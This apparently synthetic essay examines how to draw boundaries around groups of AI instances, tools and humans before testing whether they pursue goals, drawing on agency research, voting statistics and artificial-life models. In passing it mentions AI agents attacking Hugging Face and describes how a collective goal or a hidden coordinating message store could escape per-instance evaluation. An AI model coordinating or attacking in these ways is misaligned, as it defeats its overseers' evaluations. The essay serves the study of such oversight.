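# The boundary problem: deciding which AI systems and humans form a goal-directed collective

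## Why a test for collective goals needs a boundary first

The boundary problem is the question of which things count as one system when asking whether that system pursues a goal. Philosophers and biologists have asked this question about cells and organisms for decades. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because people run AI models in groups where many copies of a model work at the same time, exchange messages, use software tools and take instructions from humans. Anyone who suspects such a group of pursuing a goal has to say who and what is in it.

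A *component* is anything that might belong to the system, such as a model, a copy of a model running on one task (an *instance*), a person, a tool, or a store of messages. The *boundary* separates the components being assessed from their environment. A *candidate unit* is a set of components that someone proposes as one agent before testing it. An *agency test* is a procedure for determining whether, or how far, a candidate unit pursues a goal.

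### The thermostat

A person sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat switches a heater on and off, and the room stays near 20 degrees. Is anything here pursuing that temperature as a goal?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. To apply this to the thermostat, they imagine a heater that cools the room when it runs. The thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold, making it colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about this heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

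Other boundaries give other results, even with the same wiring and weather. If the resident is inside the boundary, the unit adapts, because a shivering resident will eventually pull the plug. If only the thermostat and the heater are inside, the swap changes the unit itself rather than its surroundings, so the experiment no longer tests what it was meant to test. If the room is inside as well, the temperature becomes an internal state of the unit, and little is left outside for the unit to steer.

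*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a test for whether a system is an agent, but the test assumes "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. It compares two explanations of a record of those inputs and outputs. The system could be a device, which follows some rule from input to output, or an agent, which more or less maximises some reward. If the two explanations start with even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is the likelihood of the record under the agent explanation, divided by the sum of the two likelihoods. Even with the boundary fixed, some cases remain unclear. A thermostat is borderline because "if it is too cold, heat" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

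### Agents, goals and collectives

A much-cited definition of an agent comes from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate it as four conditions:

1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings qualifies; a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not.
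3. It has a goal or norm that regulates its dealings with the environment.
4. It adapts, choosing outputs in the light of its inputs so as to steer towards the goal.

The original has three conditions because it combines goal and adaptation into one. In the restated version, an observer must pick a boundary before anyone can check the other three conditions. A system that fails any of them is not an agent.

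*Goal-directedness* is the part of agency that tests usually try to measure, and it can come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) say in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a system's choices are directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict them by assuming the system is optimising that goal. A *collective*, such as two AI instances and the person instructing them, is a candidate unit with several components, at least some of which could be candidate units on their own. The collective is an agent if the whole meets the four conditions, whether or not any member does.

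### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that each of the four conditions depends on a commitment the observer must make. The four commitments, which they collectively call a reference frame, are a boundary, a way to tell whether the system causes its own actions, a principle for what counts as meaningful goal pursuit, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

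In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, an observer may count a stick as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary can change a theoretical guarantee in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In its smallest example, a learner sees screen A or screen B with equal probability. The only available action earns 1 point on A and 0 on B, and the learner predicts 0.5 points every time. If the two screens count as different situations, the prediction is off by half a point on each, and a standard theorem guarantees an average score of only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. If a preprocessing step makes the screens look identical and counts as part of the environment, there is just one situation, the prediction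 is exactly right, and the same theorem guarantees 0.5.

The learner behaves the same way and earns the same 0.5 on average under both descriptions. Jiang states that the boundary does not affect the algorithm's behaviour, but does affect the quantities theorists use to describe what the learner is trying to do, such as the best available policy. This is enough to support a claim about descriptions of agents, which is what Abel and colleagues need. However, the numbered proposition they cite from Jiang addresses a related question, whether anyone can verify certain theoretical assumptions from ordinary data.

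To identify the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' method, which looks for agents in a causal model. The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, whether the method finds an agent in a model of a thermostat depends on whether the model includes the thermostat's designers.

On adaptation, the cited earlier work by Abel and others showed that every policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes an observer agrees to count. For example, a fixed table that lists an action for every input adapts by one standard, since its output changes when the input changes, but never adapts by a stricter standard, because the table itself stays the same.

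Abel and colleagues present three of their four claims as adaptations of other people's results. The exception is the claim about goals. In support of it, they cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's classical finding that behaviour alone never determines a single reward function. But the further step, that any principle for picking out the *meaningful* goals is itself an arbitrary choice, is philosophical. So is the step from the four claims to the conclusion that agency as a whole depends on the frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

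The cited results show that an observer has to choose something before a test can run, but they don't show that the choice is arbitrary in the sense that every option is equally good. Abel and colleagues leave this open and give no rule for choosing a frame. They do suggest that someone might develop one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system should be treated as an agent when doing so helps to predict it. A *boundary rule* would be a rule of this kind for choosing the boundary, and it would pick candidate units without considering what the agency test will return.

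### Every system maximises something

Any agency test has to deal with the fact that every system perfectly maximises a utility function that gives the same value *c* to every possible outcome. Whatever the system does, its expected utility is *c*, and no other action would have given it more. This is true of a rock, a broken thermostat, or a set made up of a rock, a thermostat and a chess club. A test that only requires a system to maximise *some* goal will therefore pass everything.

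A less obvious version defines the goal from the system's behavior, assigning utility 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees then has the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and always achieves it.

MacDermott and colleagues rule out the constant goal by subtracting a baseline. Their score measures how much better the best-fitting model of goal-seeking behaviour predicts what the system does than pure chance would. It is the model's average log-probability minus that of chance. In their example, a mouse can step towards some cheese or away from it. If it steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always does so, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. With a constant utility, neither step is better than the other, so the best model is chance itself and the score is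 zero.

Goals tailored to fit a system's behaviour need a different remedy. MacDermott and colleagues mention two: penalise complicated utility functions, or allow only goals about variables other than the system's own actions. They prefer the second, and warn that any system with fixed responses gets the top score when goals may refer to its own actions. But excluding a system's own actions requires knowing where the system ends. If the system is just the thermostat, its action is a signal to the heater, and the room's temperature is an acceptable variable for its goal. If the system also includes the heater and the room, the temperature is part of what the system itself does, and a high score for controlling it starts to look trivial.

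### Is agency a fact about the system?

Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the way Abel and colleagues use their definition. The original definition requires an agent to define *its own* individuality, so it isn't enough that an observer can draw a line around it. They argue that if a system needs an observer to mark it off from its environment, then the observer, being an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. Some systems must therefore mark themselves off. Living cells are the standard example, because a cell is a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts. In their 2025 restatement, Abel and colleagues require only that the system *has* a boundary, and they let the observer pick it. The argument about Bohr's stick works against this weaker condition, but it is much less clear that it works against the original one.

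*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the regress argument, then sets self-drawn boundaries aside and models how a system initiates its own actions. The regress seems to be a problem for observer-drawn boundaries as a full account of what agency is. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to test a particular group of AI instances, because they can draw a boundary without first explaining how observers come to exist.

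The strict condition is also hard to apply to artificial systems. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) applies it to human groups and to humans coupled with machines, and concludes that both can be agents because they contain living people. Tomczyk writes that artificial systems have no such genuine limits, because a designer has always drawn them, and that whether a wholly artificial system could qualify needs separate treatment. An investigator who accepted this could say little about a group of AI instances, however it behaved.

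*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a position in between by separating "agenthood" from "agency". A system has agenthood if it has a stable inside and outside, with an interface through which the inside can act. It has agency if it can make a difference through that interface, meaning that different available actions lead to different futures outside. This distinction guards against mistaking an outside schedule for a choice, which is easy to do with simple systems. For example, a heater on a timer comes on every morning before the resident gets up because of its schedule, though it looks as if it is choosing to be considerate.

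Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to frame-dependence, though only in a footnote. If agency depends on the observer's frame, they write, it becomes "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They instead sort systems into three classes by how they work internally. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have memory but fixed rules. Class III systems have rules that change with the system's own activity. Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient. On these grounds, they deny that the thermostat is an agent.

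The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective, as speed does. Once someone has fixed the boundary and the variables, an experiment can determine whether the unit would adapt to a heater that cools, and the observer does not decide the result. But the objection does show that a rule for choosing frames is missing. If nothing constrains the choice, an observer who dislikes a verdict can keep changing the frame until the verdict changes.

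The three classes also need a boundary. Kagan and colleagues assign a system to the highest class of processing that it contains, so any set with one adaptive member is in Class III. A thermostat and the person living with it would qualify, and so would a thermostat and that person's cat. Kagan and colleagues concede that fuzzy boundaries complicate the matter, above all where one system operates inside another.

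Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further than Abel and colleagues and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Part of their case is about how finely to describe a goal, since a mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or an end to hunger. Their most important point for collectives is that when two mice's decisions depend on each other, the causal diagram contains loops, and methods that assume a single agent in an otherwise passive world no longer apply. Game theory has replacements, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

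Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to detect goals from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, since Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result. The difficulty with two mice seems more serious.

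Instead of measuring goal-directedness, they propose simulating many agents in a realistic environment and watching whether goal-directed patterns arise. This avoids having to specify a goal in advance, but the observer still has to draw a boundary by deciding whose behaviour makes up the pattern. The two camps also disagree less than the title suggests. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the *evidence* that a chosen set of variables gives about goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may only mean that the wrong variables were chosen.

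### Two ways for a boundary to go wrong

A *gerrymandered boundary* is one that somebody draws to make a set of components pass or fail a test, with no independent reason for choosing that set. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a "workplace" consisting of a table, a pen, paper, a computer and a lamp. Nothing unites these objects except that people may find it useful to treat them as one system, and the set would fail any sensible agency test. If the woman who works there were included, the set would pass, because it would then answer letters, meet deadlines and change its plans when the computer crashes, even though she supplies everything that makes it pass. Someone who wanted the set to fail could likewise exclude her. An investigator who tries enough groupings will also find some that pass by luck.

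*Nested collectives* raise a different difficulty, because every boundary may be reasonable. Suppose that in a block of flats, each flat's thermostat and radiator hold the temperature the tenant has chosen. All the flats share one boiler, which the caretaker turns down whenever the month's fuel bill gets too high. Each flat's heating can reasonably be treated as a unit with the goal of a warm flat, and the whole building's heating, including the caretaker, as a unit with the goal of a low bill. In a cold January these goals conflict, and since the same radiators belong to both units, the question of what "the heating" is trying to do has no single answer.

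Both difficulties bear on the risks from AI. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers concentrate too much on what individual models can do and so underestimate what models do together. They say that interaction among fairly simple agents, people and the environment could give the whole a kind of agency that the parts lack. Their position paper draws its mechanisms from other fields and does not demonstrate such a collective. If they are right, an evaluator who tests each instance separately could find nothing worrying in any of them and miss a goal that only the group pursues.

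Miehling and colleagues also had to choose a boundary. Their "agentic system" includes language models with their tools, and the human who sets the task, answers questions and approves actions. They put the computers, other people and other such systems in the environment. This is a sensible choice for an office assistant, but it means that a goal the test finds in the whole system may belong to the *operator*, the human who starts, instructs, approves or stops the instances. The test alone can't show whether the goal is the operator's or the whole system's.

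## A class of exam-takers scored as one student

In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance* (1996), the political scientist Nicholas Miller reviewed 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to undergraduates over about twenty years. To each test he added an imaginary student, C, who gave the class's most common answer to each question. If the right answer tied with a wrong one for most common, C got half credit.

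The average student got 61.7% of the questions right, and C got 86.6%. C beat the class average on all 127 tests. The best real student usually beat C, with an average of 92.1%, but C came first or tied for first on 28% of the tests and had a median rank of third.

C was a by-product of many students each trying to pass, and they had no chance to deliberate. Someone who saw only C's answer sheets would still think that a strong student had written them.

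### Why the most common answer is usually right

The standard explanation is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If each person is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

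With 101 such people, about 61 will be right on average. A majority needs only 51, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. Condorcet's theorem generalises this. If the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The voters don't need to talk, divide up the work or know that there is a vote.

Multiple-choice questions make it even easier for C to answer correctly, because the wrong votes are split among several options. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 know the answer to a question with four options, and the other 80 guess. The right answer gets about 20 + 20 = 40 votes and each wrong answer gets about 20, so C is right even though about 60% of the class is wrong.

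The theorem also explains why C didn't score 100%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 35.2% of the time, and among 101 only about 2%. Miller found that on some of his questions, a large share of the class chose the same wrong option. When he reused such a question in another semester, the answers clustered the same way.

### Is the class an agent?

The philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the theory that companies and states can be agents in their own right, retells Miller's study in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026). He uses it as an example of pooling judgments, which he treats separately from group agency. For List, an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with that environment to pursue them, so a crowd flowing through a public space isn't an agent, whatever patterns form in it.

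Each student meets these conditions, but it is harder to tell whether the class does. A careless version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment with the cooling heater could lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the university announced that wrong answers would now earn marks and right ones would lose them. The students would start giving wrong answers, so C would too and would seem to have adapted.

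But this experiment changes the effects of each student's own answers. To test the class, an experimenter should change only the effects of C's answers. Suppose the dean promises everyone a holiday if C fails. A student who answers wrongly would lose marks and have almost no influence on C, so most students would answer as before. The class doesn't adapt to the effects of its collective answers. If the students met beforehand, agreed to answer wrongly and found a way to punish anyone who didn't, C would fail on purpose, and the case for calling the class an agent would be much stronger.

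### Putting the counter inside the boundary

C has no answers until somebody counts the students' answers. If the boundary contains only the students, the unit produces a pile of answer sheets. If it also contains Miller, the unit takes in exam questions and produces a single answer sheet, so an agency test at least has something to examine.

The test's result then depends on how the counter works. Miller applied a fixed rule that a short computer program could have applied instead. Even with that program inside the boundary, the unit doesn't respond to the effects of C's answers.

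A different counter might want C to win. After seeing C fall for trick questions, this counter could give the best students two votes each. The unit would then correct its mistakes and probably pass a test for adaptation. However, the counter would be doing all the adapting, using the students as a source of information, much as a politician uses an opinion poll. We can check for this by repeating the test with the boundary drawn around the counter alone and the answer sheets treated as input. If the counter passes just as easily with the students outside the boundary, the first result is no reason to call the whole set an agent.

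### The same vote with copies of a language model

AI developers use C's method on purpose, under the name *self-consistency*. They run a language model many times on the same question and return the most common answer. The instances don't exchange anything.

In *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), Bay and Yearick analysed records of 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 77% of the time, and the most common answer was right on 87% of the problems. For every problem, at least one of the 10,000 answers was right. Further sampling can't raise the 87%, because on the remaining problems the answer the model gives most often is wrong, as the most common answer among Miller's students was on trick questions.

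The LSAT, the multiple-choice test for admission to American law schools, is a closer match to Miller's exams. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, collected five answers from each of eight models to each of 1,037 past questions. Voting added 3.9 and 4.9 percentage points for two small models, but less than 2 points for each of six frontier models from 2025. The frontier models had little room to improve, since they already scored 94% or more. They also tended to give the same wrong answer all five times, and voting can't correct those errors.

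A rise in average accuracy can also hide worse results on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave 198 graduate-level science questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Voting over 64 answers made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions, but average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% because a few large gains outweighed the many losses.

Agreement between instances is poor evidence that they form a unit, because it can come from a common cause. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compares stock-market predictions by three models, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. At their measured accuracy of about 60%, a majority vote of three independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority was right 59.9% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones by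 the usual formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of voters and ρ the correlation. Similar training data or the same misleading news could produce this pattern without any contact between the models, though an investigator who saw only the predictions might suspect coordination.

A boundary rule shouldn't include a component just because the group does worse without it. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimates that, on a 30-problem mathematics exam, voting over unlimited answers from one model would score 90.0%, voting over a weaker model's would score 73.0%, and a weighted vote combining the two would score 93.3%. Such a rule would put both models in the same unit for a gain of one problem, although neither has any influence on the other.

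Interaction between instances can produce results that counting their separate answers could not. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which randomly paired instances each picked a word and earned a reward if the words matched. Some populations settled on the word their members individually disfavoured. This is a genuine group effect, although a shared convention falls far short of a goal.

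Coordination doesn't have to improve performance, either. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten instances guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The instances couldn't communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl found stable coordination only in groups where each instance had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do. Those groups did not succeed significantly more often than the rest. Miller's class, by contrast, performed well without coordinating, so a group's score is little help in deciding whether it is a unit.

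### A million possible groups

Miller counted everyone who took each test, so he couldn't pick members to make C look good. People who investigate AI systems usually have no list of members, so they must decide which instances, tools, message stores and people to test as one unit.

Each of 20 components can be in or out of a set, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty sets. Suppose none of them is an agent and the agency test wrongly passes 1% of non-agents. On average, about 10,500 sets will pass. Because the sets overlap, their results are not independent, so the actual number could be much higher or lower, but the average stays the same. Each extra component roughly doubles the number of sets, so 30 components give more than a billion.

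These chance results can look convincing in an exam room. Suppose 20 students guess every answer on a test of ten true-or-false questions. They can form 524,288 groups with an odd number of members. Each group's majority answer has a one-in-two chance of being right on any question, and a 1-in-1,024 chance of being right on all ten. On average, 512 groups will have a perfect score. An investigator could report every answer accurately and still present any of these groups as a panel of experts.

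One response is to make the test stricter as the number of attempts grows. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether weighting votes by confidence beats simple voting, across 280 combinations of voting method, dataset and model. Five combinations looked significant, but chance alone would have produced about 14, and none survived a correction for the number of comparisons. For a million groups, keeping the overall risk of a false pass at 5% would require a risk of about 1 in 21 million for each group. Few real collectives would leave enough evidence to pass such a test. The correction also depends on a complete count of attempts, including groups that the investigator looked at and dropped without reporting them.

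### Choosing members after seeing the outcome

An investigator can gerrymander a group without searching through a million candidates or intending to deceive anyone. They may leave out an instance because it "wasn't really involved", when the only evidence for this is that it did nothing towards the suspected goal. The remaining instances then look more united than the original set. Investigators find it hard to avoid starting from the outcome after an incident, and those who investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face faced this difficulty.

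Bahuguna measured a mild version of the effect. For each science question, he picked the number of votes, from seven options between 1 and 64, that gave the best accuracy. This raised average accuracy from 34.2% for a single answer to 48.6%, a gain of about 14 points. But he used the same answers to choose the number of votes and to score the choice. Using half the answers to choose and the other half to score lowered the result, and Bahuguna puts the realistic gain at 10 to 12 points. This inflation came from only seven options per question, and there are far more ways to choose the members of a group.

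### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to name the unit before looking at the results. Bahuguna formed his main hypotheses on 47 of the questions, then committed to them publicly before analysing the other 151. Althoubi wrote down 16 numerical predictions in advance. Five failed, and three of those failures forced Althoubi to rewrite or withdraw a claim, which suggests that the predictions constrained what Althoubi could claim. But naming the unit in advance doesn't stop someone from choosing a boundary that suits them from the start. A company that wants its AI system to pass as harmless can declare every instance a separate unit, or leave out the message store through which the instances coordinate. Naming the unit in advance also doesn't help with an incident that nobody expected.

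If the results influenced which group investigators chose, they can test the same group on fresh data. In the guessing example, an average of 512 groups got ten out of ten. If all the students guess on another ten questions, an average of half a group will have a perfect score on both tests. Fresh data removes the effect of luck, but not of an error that repeats. C beat the class average 127 times out of 127 and would very likely do so again, even if the class is not an agent. Likewise, a group that passes only because it contains one very capable person will keep passing as long as that person stays in it.

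Comparing a suspected group with randomly drawn groups of the same size shows how unusual its result is. If a third of the random groups pass the test, it means little that the suspected group passes too. Riedl used a related method, comparing each group's record with shuffled versions of it. Some shuffles mixed up which instance had made which guess, and others shifted the instances' guesses in time so that they no longer lined up. On one measure, the evidence for coordination across all 600 groups together was very strong, but only about 3.5% of the groups passed individually at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. This result supports a claim about such groups in general, but doesn't identify any particular group as a collective.

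Comparison with random groups fails in a different way when the real unit is larger than the suspected one. If all 20 components work together, random groups drawn from them will also look coordinated, so the suspected group won't stand out. A common cause can also produce a false alarm. Students who had the same misleading lecture will share more errors than students drawn at random from the whole university, even if they have never met.

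The last remedy is to penalise complicated membership rules, much as penalising complicated goals helps against the trivial goals that every system can satisfy. The rule "all instances that this operator started" would receive a smaller penalty than a list of seven unrelated serial numbers. This leaves fewer groups to test. At most 2,047 rules can be written with ten binary digits or fewer, so a test with a 1% error rate would wrongly pass about 20 groups instead of 10,500.

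But simplicity depends on vocabulary, and anyone can invent a short name for a strange set. A short rule can also select members by the outcome. "Every instance that helped with the attack" is brief, but it guarantees that the members will seem to share a goal. The penalty for complexity can also count against a real collective. Four employees from different departments who plan a theft together may have nothing in common except the plan, and a strict penalty would rank them below "everyone on the second floor".

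## A glider in the Game of Life: finding a unit from the dynamics alone

The four thieves have no department or floor in common, but an investigator could still find them by watching how people affect one another. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations, have tried to find units this way. They often work in a toy world with exactly known laws and no marked boundaries.

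The mathematician John Conway devised that world, the Game of Life, in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, that all update together at every step. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. A *glider* is a pattern of five on cells (# below) that travels diagonally across an empty grid.

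```
Start      After 1 step   After 4 steps
. # . .    . . . .        . . . .
. . # .    # . # .        . . # .
# # # .    . # # .        . . . #
. . . .    . # . .        . # # #
```

After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell down and one cell to the right. Only one of the five original cells is still part of it, and after eight steps none are.

### Which cells belong to the glider?

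A glider soon leaves the five cells it started on, so a fixed list of cells can't identify it. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer identifies a glider by its form. Beer includes 22 cells at each moment: the five that are on and the 17 off cells that touch them. The off cells matter because the pattern may fall apart if one of them is on. A glider has 16 possible configurations, since it alternates between two shapes, each of which has a mirror image and can face four ways. Beer treats gliders at successive steps as the same glider if the later one lies entirely within the area that the earlier one could have influenced.

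*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) treats each local update as a process that turns a cell on, turns it off or leaves it as it is. The result of one process helps to set the conditions for others. For a glider, the paper identifies 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. All but 32 belong to a closed network of processes that keep one another going, and this holds the glider together as its cells change. The other 32 involve "waste" cells that the glider sheds as it moves.

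On this account, the glider is the network, and the cells are what the network happens to be using. But the glider's survival also depends on cells outside it, and which cells matter changes from step to step. Beer and colleagues counted the arrangements of a glider and its surroundings in a region of 78 cells and found that the glider survives the next step in only about 1 in 800. They also acknowledge that an observer still has to choose where to draw the line between survival and destruction. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, but they could have counted one that re-forms immediately as a survivor.

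*Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory*, an undated note by the artificial-life researcher Martin Biehl, gives two reasons why the grid can't be divided into two interacting machines, the glider and everything else. First, the division would have to appear and disappear with the glider. Second, a grid can contain a glider and, further along its path, a second pattern identical to what the first will be in seventeen steps. No fixed formula can determine "the state of the glider" from such a grid, because the grid contains two different states of the same glider.

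### Splitting a pattern in every possible way

Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), sets three requirements for a definition of a unit. The definition must allow units to span several cells and moments, to move between cells, and to differ from one run of the world to the next. A list of cells fails the last requirement, even if the list changes over time, because a run with a different starting grid may have no glider in those cells.

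Biehl therefore looks for units among *patterns*. A pattern is a set of cells at particular times, together with their values, so a glider's entire path can be one pattern. A pattern counts as a unit if every part of it makes the rest more probable. The intuition is that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so someone who finds the front half of a cat can expect to find the back half too.

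The measure, *complete local integration*, compares the probability of the whole pattern *x* with the probability it would have if its parts *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on were independent:

*ι*(*x*) = min log₂ [ *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × …) ]

The minimum is over every way of splitting the pattern into two or more parts. If *ι* is above zero, the pattern is a unit.

If two fair coins always match, the probability that both show heads is 1/2, compared with 1/4 for two independent coins. There is only one way to split the pair, so when both show heads the score is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. If an unrelated third coin also shows heads, the probability of the whole pattern is 1/4. Any split that separates the matching coins still gives 1 bit. But splitting off only the third coin gives log₂(1/4 ÷ (1/2 × 1/2)) = 0, and since the lowest result counts, the three coins are not a unit.

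Taking the minimum guards well against padding a unit with irrelevant parts. A rock that is always there adds nothing to any prediction, so a thermostat and a rock together score 0. The measure doesn't involve goals, which the thesis leaves for later work, and Biehl notes that a soap bubble would also pass. The measure could therefore serve as a boundary rule, with a test for agency applied afterwards.

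The measure doesn't give a single boundary, though. In one of Biehl's examples, two independent bits keep their values for three steps. Each bit's values at any two of those steps score 1 bit, and so do its values at all three. Each bit therefore gives four overlapping units, including one that exists at the first and third steps but not at the second.

### Predicting a system's next state

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) starts from a similar problem, in which visitors to another planet have to pick out the living individuals without knowing what kind of life to expect. The paper proposes that an individual carries information from its past into its future. To apply this idea, an observer provisionally divides the world into a system and its environment, then measures how well each predicts the system's next state.

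The observer can divide the credit in two ways. The first is to credit the system with everything its present state predicts, which Krakauer and colleagues call autonomy, or *A*\*, and the environment only with what it adds. They call the environment's share non-closure, because a system is informationally closed when the environment adds nothing. The second is to credit the environment first and the system only with what it adds, which gives another measure of autonomy, *A*.

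Four versions of a lamp show how these measures differ. The environment is a switch, and the lamp and switch are each equally likely to be on or off. In all but the last version, they start out independent. All values are in bits.

| How the lamp behaves | System first (*A*\*) | Environment adds (non-closure) | Environment first | System adds (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
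| It copies the switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It changes its state if the switch is on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It keeps its state, and the switch always matches it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first lamp's future depends on itself, and the second lamp's depends on its surroundings. For the third, neither the lamp nor the switch alone gives any information about the lamp's future, but together they predict it completely. For the last, either is enough to predict the lamp's future, and an observer can't determine from the numbers which is responsible. Krakauer and colleagues think that a large gap between *A*\* and *A*, as in this last case, may be typical of colonies and other communities. They want their method to find individuals inside other individuals and to treat individuality as a matter of degree.

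To find a boundary, an observer starts with a small system and adds variables to it. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the addition was probably part of the individual. But neither measure of autonomy can fall as the system grows. Two unrelated lamps that each keep their state have an *A*\* of 2 bits together, twice that of either alone, although Biehl's measure would be 0 for the pair. Non-closure helps here, because it is already zero for one lamp and so can't fall when the observer adds the other. However, it is also zero for the whole world, which has no environment, so an observer who looks only for the best scores can end up putting everything inside the boundary.

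### Allowing only one set to count

Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, chooses between overlapping candidates by stipulation. It scores a set of components by how much the whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. As in Biehl's measure, the split that makes the least difference determines the score. An additional rule, *exclusion*, says that when sets overlap, only the one with the highest score counts. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) describes this rule as the part of the theory that assigns borders to systems.

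Suppose components A and B score 0.8 together, C and D score 0.6, and A, B and C score 0.5. The units are then AB and CD. If better connections to C raise the score of ABC to 0.9, ABC becomes a unit and both AB and CD stop being units, even if nothing has changed inside either pair.

Exclusion would rule out the four overlapping units that Biehl's measure finds in one unchanging bit. It may also suit consciousness, if each experience belongs to exactly one subject. But it is hard to see why units with goals shouldn't overlap. In the block of flats, the heating in one flat and the heating in the whole building can both reasonably count as units, but exclusion would allow only one of them. An investigator would then miss the conflict between keeping the flat warm and keeping the fuel bill low.

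The theory also assesses a system at one moment. As Biehl points out, it has no rule for deciding which set of variables at one time continues which set at another, although merging variables across time beforehand might help. Another kind of statistical boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system irrelevant to predicting the outside, and vice versa.

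Related tools can be useful after someone has drawn a boundary. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) evolved simulated creatures that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, then traced the causes of their movements. Internal elements made up a larger share of the direct causes of movement in creatures with one sensor than in creatures that did the same task with two, which makes sense because a creature that sees less has to remember more. But Juel and colleagues had decided in advance which elements were the creature's sensors, motors and internal parts.

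### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

Under statistical rules, an observer calculates where a system ends. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require an agent to mark itself off. This requirement belongs to the *enactive* approach to the mind and goes back to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's concept of *autopoiesis*, or self-production. As *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) restates the concept, the processes that regenerate a system's components also produce its boundary.

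Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, apply the idea to groups. In ordinary multi-agent software, neither the individual programs nor the group qualifies as an agent, because they don't separate themselves from their surroundings and their goals come from designers. Stapleton and Froese don't rule out that engineers could one day build a software group that qualifies, but they would hesitate to call it a collective agent, because its members would not be agents.

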